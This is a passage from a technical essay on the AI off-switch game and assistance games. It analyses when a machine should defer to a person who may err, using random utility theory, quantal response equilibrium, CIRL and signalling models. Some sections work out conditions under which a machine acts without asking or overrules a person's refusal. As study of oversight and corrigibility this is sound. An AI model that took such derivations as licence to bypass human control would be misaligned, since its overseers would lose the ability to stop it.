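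A gap of this size can change the machine's choice. If the action also has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm worth −5, and the person always stops it in that case, then acting is worth 4.0 and deferring is worth 4.32. The formula values deferring at only 3.6, so a machine that relied on the formula would wrongly act without asking.

The proof that a p-rational person is equivalent to a rational player with a random utility function holds, since it allows p to vary with U. Wängberg and colleagues then make an error by merging all the positive values of U into one branch and all the negative values into another. This doesn't affect the person, whose best answer depends only on the sign of U, but the machine's best choice also depends on which values the person gets wrong.

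The formula can be repaired by weighting each decision by what is at stake in it. Let p(U) be the probability that the person chooses correctly when the action is worth U, and define

$$w_+ = \frac{E[p(U)\,U \mid U \ge 0]}{e_+}, \qquad w_- = \frac{E[p(U)\,|U| \mid U < 0]}{|e_-|}$$

Here w₊ is the share of the possible good that the person lets through, and w₋ is the share of the possible harm that they stop. Replacing p₊ and p₋ with w₊ and w₋ makes the formula exact for any pattern of errors, because it then equals E[π(U)U], the general value of deferring in the original game. In the example with values of 1 and 9, the person allows 80 per cent of good actions but 96 per cent of the possible good, which gives 0.96 × 5 = 4.8.

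The drawback of the repair is that the machine needs more information. It can estimate p₊ from how often the person accepts good actions, but to estimate w₊ it also needs the value of each of those actions.

### Who the unweighted formula misjudges

A noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, whether the action is good or bad, so the unweighted formula undervalues deferring to them. In the Gaussian example with β = 1, μ = 1 and σ = 2, the incentive to defer was 0.21. Using p₊ and p₋ without weighting reduces it to about 0.04, because this overestimates the average loss from the person's mistakes as 0.35 instead of 0.19. If μ is 1.5, the machine acts without asking under the unweighted formula, although under the exact rule it defers up to μ = 2. The files example doesn't have this problem because it has only one possible positive value and one possible negative value,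 so there is nothing to average.

Enke and colleagues found that students in Nairobi made errors about as often when the reward was 100 times larger. The unweighted formula should work better for people like them, since weighting changes nothing if their errors are unrelated to the stakes.

The formula can even misjudge someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't have all the facts. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a machine that writes code to delete some files for a person. The code works on either the old version of the person's operating system or the new one, but not on both. There are four equally likely cases:

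| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Person has the new version | −1 | 5 |

The person knows which version they have but not which code the machine has written. In the original example the machine can see what kind of code it has, but in this comparison it knows neither the kind of code nor the person's version. Running the code is worth −1 on average to a person with the old version and 2 to a person with the new one, so a rational person agrees to run it only if they have the new version.

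This person allows one of the two cases that turn out well and stops one of the two that turn out badly, so p₊ = p₋ = ½, the same as for someone flipping a coin. The unweighted formula gives deferring a value of 0.25, less than the 0.5 from running the code without asking, but deferring is actually worth 1. The person lets through 5 of the 8 units of good and stops 5 of the 6 units of harm, and using these shares in place of p₊ and p₋ gives the correct value.

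### Whether anyone wants the worse option

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, accept that Wängberg and colleagues' version is more rigorous as game theory but call its setting artificial. That version represents a person who errs as someone who minimises their own utility, though people who make mistakes are not usually trying to make themselves worse off. Benavoli and colleagues call this assumption "counterintuitive", and "unrealistic" in their later paper on incomplete preferences.

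One reply is that the anti-rational type is only a mathematical device, and the equivalence holds even if nobody has ever had the utility function −u. The machine's payoff depends on how often the person allows each action, so a slip that happens one time in ten has the same effect as a one-in-ten chance of meeting someone who wants the opposite.

Game theorists often redescribe players in this way. Harsanyi needed to describe a player who might not have a certain strategy available, so he gave the player the strategy with a payoff so low that they would never use it. The payoff need not reflect a real preference. A general without artillery can be modelled as getting a very low payoff from firing it, even if he has no dislike of doing so. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, prove more broadly that any finitely repeated game with players bound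 to follow a fixed plan is strategically equivalent to one in which all players have ordinary payoffs and are unsure of one another's.

Benavoli and colleagues' model of error is similar. They add random noise to the utility of each option and let the person choose the option with the higher total. That person is maximising a random utility function, and the noise is part of their type. If the noise on each option is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and one option is better by 1, the person chooses it about 76 per cent of the time. A person given the utility function u with probability 0.76 and −u with probability 0.24 would choose it equally often. Noise is a much more natural description of a slip, but in the off-switch game the machine would get the same expected payoff from deferring to either person.

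The bookkeeping defence is weaker in longer games. In the off-switch game, the person makes a single move at the end, so an anti-rational type can only give the wrong answer. With several moves, a player who wanted the opposite of u could plan ahead, such as by answering well at first to win the machine's trust. Someone who just makes mistakes would not do this. Weinstein and Yildiz's result suggests that suitable payoffs could still reproduce the mistakes, but those payoffs might have to be more complicated than −u.

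How often chance draws the type would also matter. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time and makes independent mistakes gets two decisions in a row wrong 1 per cent of the time. If chance instead draws their type only once, they get both wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a machine that had caught the first mistake could safely do the opposite of whatever they said next.

Benavoli and colleagues also object that the machine in this model never learns the person's preferences. They want the model to follow three principles: the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Treating the type as bookkeeping does not answer this objection. The person's answer carries information, as the traveller's refusal did, but the game ends before the machine can use it for anything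 else. The machine also needs p₊ and p₋ to decide whether to ask, and the game has no earlier stage in which it could estimate them by observing the person.

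## Which mistakes a random utility function can describe, and whether the noise is taste or error

The two utility functions in Wängberg and colleagues' model, u and −u, can describe every mistake a person can make between two options, but not every mistake among three or more. A larger collection can include utility functions that rank a middling option first, so it can describe many more mistakes. Psychologists and economists worked out long ago exactly which patterns of choice fit a random utility function, but whether the randomness is part of what the person wants is much less settled.

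### From lights and sounds to commuters

*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces random choice models to the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), who wanted to explain how people compare two lights or two sounds. Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its intensity or, in economics, its payoff. Someone offered payoffs of 3 and 1 has a 75 per cent chance of choosing the 3. The rule fails for negative payoffs, and adding 10 to both payoffs lowers that chance to 54 per cent, although the difference between the options is the same. Replacing each payoff u with exp(u/β) solves both problems and gives the noisily rational rule.

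Economists reached the same rule in a different way. In an account for Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden describes starting from a population whose tastes vary. As the cost of one option rises, more and more people switch to another, so the share choosing each option changes smoothly even though every individual takes what they like best.

As in Benavoli and colleagues' model of error, the person picks the option i with the highest total uᵢ + εᵢ. An observer can model the utility uᵢ, but only the person sees the shock εᵢ. The noisily rational rule follows if the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right:

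$$P(\varepsilon_i \le t) = \exp\left(-e^{-t/\beta - c}\right)$$

The constant c ≈ 0.577 makes the average shock zero. Write Fᵢ(t) for the probability that option i's total is at most t, which is exp(−e^((uᵢ−t)/β − c)). Its density is (1/β)e^((uᵢ−t)/β − c)Fᵢ(t). Option i wins with a total of t if every other total is below t, so

$$P(i) = \int \frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{(u_i - t)/\beta - c} \prod_j F_j(t)\, dt = e^{u_i/\beta} \int \frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{-t/\beta - c} \prod_j F_j(t)\, dt$$

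The last integral is the same for every option, so the probabilities are proportional to exp(uᵢ/β), as the noisily rational rule requires. According to *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), McFadden proved conversely in 1974 that if choices follow this formula, the unobserved part of utility must have this distribution.

The product of the Fⱼ is also the probability that the best total is at most t. Multiplying it out gives another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, and its average is

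$$E\left[\max_j (u_j + \varepsilon_j)\right] = \beta \log \sum_j \exp(u_j/\beta)$$

Economists call this quantity the log-sum. It is the utility the person can expect from the menu if the shocks are real parts of their utility.

### What one menu can show

Any choice frequencies from a single menu fit some random utility function. Suppose customers at a café order tea 50 per cent of the time, coffee 30 per cent and juice 20 per cent. These frequencies fit a random utility function that ranks tea first with probability 0.5, coffee with probability 0.3 and juice with probability 0.2. The same function would fit even if juice were the best drink for everyone and four orders in five were mistakes.

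The model rules out some patterns of choice only if the distribution of utility functions stays the same across several menus. A customer who orders tea when coffee and juice are also available ranks tea above both, and would still order it if the juice ran out. Adding an option therefore can't make an existing one more popular, a property economists call regularity.

Regularity holds for every random utility function, but it is not enough to guarantee that one exists. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, found a stronger set of conditions. Let p(x, M) be the probability of choosing x from menu M, let A be the full menu, and let B be any set of options that leaves out x. Then define

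$$K(x, B) = \sum_{C \subseteq B} (-1)^{|B| - |C|}\, p(x, A \setminus C)$$

where |B| is the number of options in B and A∖C is the full menu with the options in C removed. If B contains only y, this is p(x, A∖{y}) − p(x, A), the increase in x's popularity when y disappears. The people who switch to x are those who rank y first and x second. In general, K(x, B) is the probability that a person ranks everything in B above x and x above everything else. A probability can't be negative, so every K must be at least zero.

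Falmagne proved in 1978 that these conditions are also sufficient, so if no K is negative, some random utility function produces all the choice frequencies. If every possible ranking of the options has some chance of occurring, as with Gumbel shocks, every K is strictly positive. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives strict positivity of every K as an exact test for that case.

An example with four drinks shows what regularity misses. Customers choose tea half the time when the only alternative is coffee, and tea stays at 50 per cent when juice alone or water alone is added. But when both are added, tea drops to 30 per cent. Tea never gains from an extra option, so regularity holds. Yet with B = {juice, water}, K is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2. Among the customers who prefer tea to coffee, nobody ranks juice above tea, or adding juice alone would have attracted some of them. The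 same is true of water, so offering both should have left tea at 50 per cent.

Checking every condition takes a lot of data. Ten options make 1,023 possible menus and 5,120 values of K.

### A mistake that does not fit

Huber, Payne and Puto reported the attraction effect, a well-known violation of regularity, in 1982. Suppose a machine offers travellers a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one, and half choose each. It then adds a flight that is as fast as the expensive one but costs even more. Nobody takes the new flight, but 60 per cent now choose the original fast one, because it looks like a bargain by comparison. A single random utility function can't explain both results, because at least 60 per cent of travellers would have to prefer the fast flight to the slow one, but only half chose it when those were the only two.

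Frederick, Lee and Baskin found in 2014 that the effect often disappears when people see pictures of the options or try them instead of reading numbers about them. But a machine that presents its suggestions as a table of prices and times would be using the kind of description that produces the effect.

A random utility model could fit the attraction effect if the distribution of utility functions changed with the menu, but with no limit on those changes it would fit any data. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) takes a more limited approach. It lets a person's utility for an option depend on how the option is framed, and extends the Block–Marschak conditions to that case.

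Whether a random utility function can describe a person's mistakes doesn't depend on how large or frequent they are. It can perfectly describe an anti-rational person, who always takes the worst option. But it can't describe a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, even though the guest makes no mistake. Putting out a larger slice makes the guest take one they would otherwise have left, which violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. In the off-switch game, the person always chooses between the same two answers, so regularity can't fail. It becomes a restriction when a machine offers several actions and decides which ones to list.

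### Random preferences inside games

In 1973, Harsanyi used random preferences to explain why players in a game might appear to randomise. When players randomise in equilibrium, each is indifferent between the options they mix, so they have no reason to use exactly the probabilities that keep the other player indifferent.

Return to the thief and the policeman, but suppose undiscovered loot is worth 2 to the thief in the trunk and 1 inside the car, and the policeman gets 1 for finding it. In equilibrium, the policeman searches the trunk two times in three, and the thief uses each hiding place half the time. Now replace them, as before, with many thieves and policemen who privately like or dislike the trunk, this time by small amounts spread evenly between −w and w. Almost everyone then has a single best choice, and the equilibrium frequencies are

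$$P(\text{search trunk}) = \frac{2 + w^2}{3 + 2w^2}, \qquad P(\text{hide in trunk}) = \frac12 + \frac{w}{6 + 4w^2}$$

At w = 0.1, policemen search the trunk 66.6 per cent of the time and thieves use it 51.7 per cent of the time. As w shrinks towards zero, the frequencies approach 2/3 and 1/2, even though no player chooses at random. Harsanyi's purification theorem extends this result to the equilibria of almost all games. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) uses similar shocks in games with several moves to study what a player should conclude after an opponent makes a move that has zero probability in equilibrium.

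In Harsanyi's theorem the shocks shrink to zero, but McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) kept them at a realistic size in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses better options more often than worse ones and correctly anticipates that the other players are just as noisy. As the noise disappears, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

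For example, Goeree and colleagues describe a location that becomes less attractive as it fills up. Going is worth 5/3 − p to each visitor when a share p of people go, and staying away is worth 0.5. Even if everyone goes, going is worth 2/3, so perfectly rational people would all go. A noisily rational person with β = 0.5 who expected everyone else to go would go only 58 per cent of the time. But some people stay away, which makes going more attractive, so 71 per cent of people go in the quantal response equilibrium.

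A noisily rational equilibrium can be read as rational play by people with random preferences. It is a Bayesian equilibrium if each player's payoff shocks are private and independent of everyone else's, and everybody knows the distribution. Liu and Maccheroni (2021), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, show that it is consistent with a population of rational people who have idiosyncratic preferences and assume that everyone else is rational too. However, Goeree and colleagues note that an equilibrium built on Luce's original ratio rule can't generally be explained by adding private shocks to payoffs.

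Quantal response equilibrium became popular because it often fits laboratory games better than Nash equilibrium does. In the centipede game, two players alternate, each choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. For example, the first player can take $4 and leave $1, or pass and let the second take $8 and leave $2. The first player, reasoning backwards from the last turn, should take the money immediately, but Goeree and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent do. Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey found in a 1996 study of centipede games that quantal response equilibrium explained the data better than the other models they tried.

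### How much a good fit proves

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that a good fit in a single game may not be evidence for the model. In any game with finitely many strategies, if every strategy has some chance of being played, some set of payoff shocks averaging zero makes the behaviour a quantal response equilibrium. This holds even if the shocks must be independent across strategies, or if they must all have the same distribution. The proof also covers a person choosing alone.

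Goeree and colleagues give a simple version with two options worth 1 and 2. The better option has no shock. The worse one has a shock of 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The person chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time, because the positive shock raises its value to 3.

Giving both shocks the same distribution doesn't prevent this. Haile and colleagues use a construction equivalent to spinning a pointer on a circular dial marked from −6 to 6. The pointer's position is the better option's shock, and the position 1.2 units further round is the worse option's shock. Both shocks are spread evenly from −6 to 6. The worse option's shock is 1.2 higher unless the extra distance passes the end of the dial, which happens one time in ten. Since 1.2 exceeds the difference in value between the options, the person again picks the worse option 90 per cent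 of the time.

If known payoffs place no restriction on behaviour in a single game, then a machine trying to learn what someone wants can learn nothing about their unknown payoffs from how they play that game. Haile and colleagues note that this is worse than ordinary ambiguity, where the data rule out at least some possibilities.

Goeree and colleagues reply that the criticism has little practical importance because almost every application assumes independent and identically distributed shocks. Under that assumption, a person is equally likely to choose either of two equally good options, and chooses the worse of two options at most half the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had earlier proposed a "regular" version of the equilibrium that restricts choice probabilities directly. In this version, every option has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising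 an option's expected payoff raises its probability, and options with higher expected payoffs are chosen more often.

These restrictions rule out both 90 per cent examples, but also some real mistakes. A person who consistently misunderstands what an action will do may pick the worse option most of the time. Unrestricted shocks can describe that person's choices, but they can describe anyone else's equally well.

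Even the standard assumptions sometimes restrict behaviour very little. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper in which each player has three strategies. Once the noise is fairly low, players almost never use one of the three. But adjusting the noise level in the noisily rational version can produce almost any split between the other two in which players choose the Nash strategy at least as often as the remaining one.

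Comparing several games is a better test, provided the shocks have the same distribution in all of them. Suppose the payoffs change, and we rank a player's strategies by how much each gained relative to the average. Haile and colleagues prove that, for any k, the top k strategies must together become at least as likely as before. They also show how to apply the Block–Marschak conditions by removing a player's strategies one at a time, in games where the opponent's payoffs don't depend on what that player does.

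Evidence for the assumption of constant shocks is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite one study in which a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, and another that formally tested and rejected the assumption. A third found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games, and suggested that the noise changes with the scale of the payoffs. That would weaken the prediction that errors become rare when the stakes are high. Enke and colleagues' experiment in Nairobi also cast doubt on that prediction.

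### Choices that look random only from outside

Rust extended random utility to decisions over time in a 1987 study of when a bus company replaces its engines. The manager sometimes replaces one engine and keeps another with the same mileage in service. A model without noise, in which the best decision depends only on what the records contain, would give one of those decisions a probability of zero.

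Rawat and Rust describe the solution. The manager sees everything in the records, s, plus a shock for each action that the records leave out, perhaps because one engine sounds worse than another. The manager's best choice is completely determined by s and the shocks together, but it looks random to an observer who sees only s. With independent Gumbel shocks, the probability of action a is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where

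$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\, E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and δ is the weight the manager puts on the next period relative to this one. V is the log-sum again, so the manager plans knowing that tomorrow's shocks will be visible before tomorrow's decision.

Rawat and Rust acknowledge that the assumptions about the shocks are restrictive and chosen largely to keep the calculations manageable. One is that the shocks must be independent from one choice to the next. A traveller with an unobserved dislike of an airline would break this assumption, since the dislike would affect every booking.

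The average shock for the action a person chooses is −β log P(a | s), which is largest for the least likely actions. Someone who takes an action with a 12 per cent chance has, on average, an unseen reason worth 2.13β for doing so. Averaged over the person's choices, the shock is β times the entropy of those choices, a standard measure of their randomness.

Many researchers in inverse reinforcement learning get the same equations by assuming that people receive a bonus for behaving randomly. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone values randomness for its own sake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a reward function of this kind exists for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. If a person doesn't choose this way, the model still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's own. Even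 if they do, several reward functions can fit the same sequence of choices.

### The same behaviour with two values

Economists usually count the shocks as part of a person's good. The course slides *Discrete Choice Modeling*, for instance, measure consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a set of options, as the log-sum divided by the value of an extra unit of income. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and Wängberg and colleagues, instead treat the noise as error. They judge the outcome by U, even when the person stops a good action.

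Whether the noise is taste or error can reverse the machine's decision. Suppose an action is worth exactly 2, with β = 1 and mean-zero shocks to both allowing and stopping it. The machine is given these facts but not the values of the shocks. If it acts without asking, the expected payoff is 2. If it defers, the person allows the action with probability 0.88.

Deferring is worth 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 if the noise is error, so the machine should act, but log(1 + e²) = 2.13 if the noise is taste, so the machine should ask. The gap of 0.37 is β times the entropy of the person's choice. When the person stops the action for a genuine reason, stopping is worth 2.13 to them on average, and the action would have been worth 1.06.

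| β | Probability of allowing | Deferring, if noise is error | Deferring, if noise is taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 3.90 |

More noise makes deferring less valuable if the noise is error and more valuable if it is taste. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine certain of U should never defer to someone who makes mistakes, but their result depends on treating the noise as error. If the noise is taste, the log-sum is greater than both u and 0 for every β, so the machine should always ask when asking itself loses no utility.

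The anti-rational type raises the same issue. Suppose the action is worth 2 to a rational type that occurs with probability 0.88, and −2 to an anti-rational type that occurs with probability 0.12. If the second type only represents mistakes, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 1.76. If such people really want the opposite, acting harms them, and its average value falls to 1.52. Deferring is still worth 1.76, because they stop the action and get 0. The machine should therefore act in the first case and defer in the second, even though people behave identically in both.

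### Arguments for taste

An observer knows less about a person's circumstances than the person does. A traveller who refuses a cheaper flight may have promised to meet someone at the original airport. Haile and colleagues point out that any model of payoffs is an approximation, and that the random shock to utility can represent whatever the modeller left out. A machine that treats every unexplained refusal as an error will overrule people because of gaps in its model.

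Interpreting the noise as differences in taste is especially natural when the data come from many people. If 88 per cent of commuters take the train and 12 per cent drive, the drivers probably have different needs, and few economists would conclude that they had made a mistake.

But counting all noise as taste gives value to trivial variety. For the traveller who likes walking and the blue bus equally, adding an otherwise identical red bus raises the log-sum by β log(3/2), or about 0.41β. This gain comes partly from assuming independent shocks, since it would disappear if both buses had the same shock. Still, the noisier people's choices are, the more they appear to benefit from extra options, which is a strange conclusion if they are choosing carelessly.

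### Arguments for error

The experiments that inspired Thurstone and Luce had right answers. Someone who picks the dimmer of two lights as the brighter one has misjudged them, not expressed a preference for dim lights. Haile and colleagues also allow that the shock in a game may be a miscalculation of expected utility, perhaps because thinking takes effort. Goeree and colleagues say noise can come from limited rationality or from unobserved influences on the person, and that economists more commonly give the second explanation.

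In *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions*, Guo and Gmytrasiewicz (2011) treat the noise as error in an AI setting. Their modelling agent knows that another agent values its three possible actions at 0, 2 and 10, and initially estimates a 99 per cent chance that the other agent will choose the best one. After seeing each action chosen once, the modelling agent raises its estimate of the error rate and lowers that chance to 55 per cent. This is reasonable because the modelling agent already knows what the other agent wants. A machine still learning someone's utility function could instead explain the same three choices by weak preferences.

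The noise can also come from incomplete information about the options, rather than from a taste for the chosen option or a simple slip. Rawat and Rust cite a 2015 result by Matějka and McKay, who derive the softmax formula by modelling a person who decides how much to learn about the options before choosing. Some randomness remains because removing it would take more effort than it is worth.

### Deciding which choices count

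Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to judge what is good for people without first deciding what causes their inconsistent choices. On their approach, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses each, there is no ranking unless some of the choices can be set aside. For example, they would set aside the choice of an American visitor to Britain who looks the wrong way before stepping into the road. Independent evidence shows that the visitor failed to notice the traffic, so nobody concludes that the visitor wants to be hit by a car.

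A noisily rational person chooses each option some of the time, so this approach could not rank any options unless it set some choices aside. For the action worth 2, it would not settle whether allowing or stopping it was better. To conclude that the person should have allowed it, the machine would need evidence about the 12 per cent of cases in which they stopped it, such as a sign that they had not read the message.

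A machine that can't tell whether a refusal is taste or error can still weigh the two possibilities. A mistaken refusal loses 2, while a justified one gains about 1.07 on average. If a refusal is justified with probability q, deferring is better when 1.07q > 2(1 − q), so q must be above 65 per cent. The threshold is 28 per cent for an action worth 0.5 and 83 per cent for one worth 5. It rises because a mistaken refusal loses more when the action is worth more, while the average gain from a justified one stays close to 1.

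## Choices as messages to a machine that wants to help

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them may refuse a slightly useful action to avoid teaching it the wrong lesson. The original off-switch game does not allow for this. Such a person has to consider both what each choice achieves directly and what the machine will learn from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built a game around this idea that later work usually calls the assistance game.

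### The assistance game

An assistance game has the following parts:

- states of the world s, which both players see
- a set of actions h for the person and a set of actions a for the machine
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible preferences θ, and a reward function R(s, h, a; θ) that pays both players the same amount
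- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor δ, the weight on the next step relative to this one

Chance draws θ at the start and only the person sees it, so θ is the person's type in Harsanyi's sense. At each step both players act and see what the other did. The best pair of strategies maximises

$$E\left[\sum_t \delta^t R(s_t, h_t, a_t; \theta)\right]$$

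The machine always works for the person's reward, and only its belief about that reward changes. A machine that adopted the person's reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself after watching people drink it in the morning. The payoff doesn't reward teaching or learning for their own sake, so the person teaches only because a better-informed machine is more useful to them.

### When the best lesson is not the best choice

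In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person needs paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the machine starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The machine observes this and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person who ignored the machine would make two staples if θ were below 0.5 and two paperclips if it were above. They would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the machine expects this behaviour, and θ is 0.49:

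| Person makes | Worth | Machine then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. In general, making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each gives 51, so two staples are better only when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, everyone with θ between 0.446 and 0.554 should make one of each.

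In the assistance game, the person makes one of each deliberately, as a message to the machine. The models in the earlier sections would explain this choice differently. A noisily rational person with θ = 0.49 might make one of each by mistake, lowering their payoff by 0.02. A rational player with random preferences might do it because both items were worth the same to them at that moment.

The benefit is modest here because only one person in nine changes what they make. Averaged over all values of θ, the total rises from 69 to about 69.27. But the example proves that expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach, even when the machine interprets the person's choices as an expert's.

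Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the others. A simulated teacher visited more than one good area, which gave the robot a more accurate picture. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's. It learned best from the teacher when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. When it assumed too much, it learned nothing. When it assumed too little, it expected many different reward functions to produce the same path, so the teacher could not show it which one was correct.

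### Turning two players into one

Planning for a team whose members each know different things is extremely hard in general. The assistance game is easier because there is only one secret, θ, and only the person knows it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything the two players both see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a decision rule, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The person applies the rule to their own θ. The coordinator sees the resulting action and, knowing the rule, updates a belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

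The coordinator therefore faces a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which one agent plans without seeing the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ). For every pair of strategies in the original game, the coordinator has a plan that earns the same reward, so some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ.

The remaining difficulty is the number of decision rules. Suppose the person and the machine can each add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two possible recipes, the person has 4² = 16 possible rules and the machine has 4 possible actions, which makes 64 combinations at every step. With ten recipes, there are over four million combinations.

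Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. A plan for the machine specifies what it does now and how it will respond to each action h. Since the person knows θ, the planner can calculate how good each h would be for a person with that θ:

$$Q(s,h) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, h, a)\, V_h(s')$$

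Here s includes θ, T gives the probability of the next state, and V_h is the value of the plan that the machine follows after seeing h. A rational person picks the h with the highest Q, so the planner can discard every other rule. That leaves four options at each step instead of four million, without making the solution any worse.

This method also allows for people who make mistakes. Malik and colleagues let the person choose each action with a probability π(h | Q) that depends on the Q-values, and the value of the plan becomes

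$$V(s) = R(s) + \delta \sum_h \pi(h \mid Q)\, Q(s,h)$$

One possible model of the person's choices is the noisily rational rule, with π proportional to exp(Q/β). Unlike the person in the original off-switch game, whose π(U) is fixed, someone who follows this rule still looks ahead, because Q includes the machine's later response.

### Pedagogic people and pragmatic machines

If a person chooses actions partly to influence what the machine concludes, the machine should take this into account when it interprets those actions. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call such a person pedagogic and such a machine pragmatic. They call a machine literal if it assumes people act as though it already knew their goal.

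In one scenario, a person wants soup, but the machine considers salad more likely. Salad needs spinach and soup must not have any. The person could add spinach, but waits. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine gives salad a probability of 0.8. A literal machine might assign a 50 per cent chance that someone who wanted salad would leave the spinach to it, so it raises the probability of soup only from 0.2 to 0.33. A pragmatic machine expects a person who wants salad to make that clear. If it gives such a person only a 5 per cent chance of waiting, the same wait raises the probability of soup to 0.83.

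This reasoning could go on forever, like the beliefs about beliefs in Harsanyi's problem. Fisac and colleagues stop the regress by looking for a combination of behaviour and interpretation that fit each other. Let b be the machine's belief about θ, and suppose the person sees the machine's action a before choosing h. The person's choice and the machine's updated belief b′ then satisfy

$$\pi(h \mid s, b, a; \theta) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,b,h,a;\theta)}{\beta}\right), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi(h \mid s, b, a; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

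The two formulas depend on each other. Q includes the value of everything the machine will do once it holds belief b′, b′ depends on how the person chooses, and the person chooses according to Q. The machine picks the action with the highest expected Q under its current belief. A planner can solve the game backwards from the last step, finding a matching π and b′ at each step.

Fisac and colleagues computed the solution for a cooking game with four recipes. Converted to this section's β, with a successful meal worth 1, the pair cooked the right recipe this often:

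| Noise level β | Person acts as if alone, machine is literal | Person is pedagogic, machine is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 | 71% | 100% |

The literal machine ends up with the wrong recipe 29 per cent of the time even when the person is perfectly rational, so noise is not the only obstacle to learning from someone who isn't trying to teach. At β = 1, teaching barely helps, because the person's hints are nearly as random as their other actions. But the comparison changes both players at once, so it does not show how a pragmatic machine would do with a person who isn't teaching.

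The equations may also have several solutions. Suppose a person wants either a blue or a red object and can press a blue or a red button. If the machine fetches the object that matches the button, the person should press the button that matches the object they want. If the machine fetches the other colour, the person should press the opposite button, and Fisac and colleagues note that this pairing is just as stable. In a third, useless solution, the person presses at random and the machine ignores the buttons. If fetching the right object is worth 1 and β = 0.5, a matched pair succeeds 88 per cent of the time. A person and a machine with opposite conventions succeed only 12 per cent of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

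### The off-switch game with messages

In Wängberg and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, the machine never learns the person's preferences. Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which it can. Their version is a signalling game, in which an informed player sends a message and an uninformed player responds to it:

1. Chance draws the person's type, which consists of a utility function and random noise on the utility of each option.
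2. The person sends a message, which is a set of choices between pairs of options. In the example of a risotto, the person might prefer 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, and 7 units to 5.
3. The machine uses the message to update its belief about the utility function.
4. The machine implements a new option x, keeps the status quo o, or defers.
5. If the machine deferred, the person chooses between x and o, again with some noise.

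The machine's belief is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the utilities of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian. Similar options usually have similar utilities, so a comparison involving 6.5 units of butter also gives the machine information about 6 units. The exact belief after the message is slightly lopsided, and Benavoli and colleagues approximate it with another Gaussian process.

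Their formula for the value of deferring is long, but it becomes much shorter if we measure everything relative to the status quo. Let the machine's belief about the gain from x have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the noise on each option have standard deviation τ. Then

$$V_{\text{defer}} = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{S}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{S}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{S}\right), \qquad S = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2}$$

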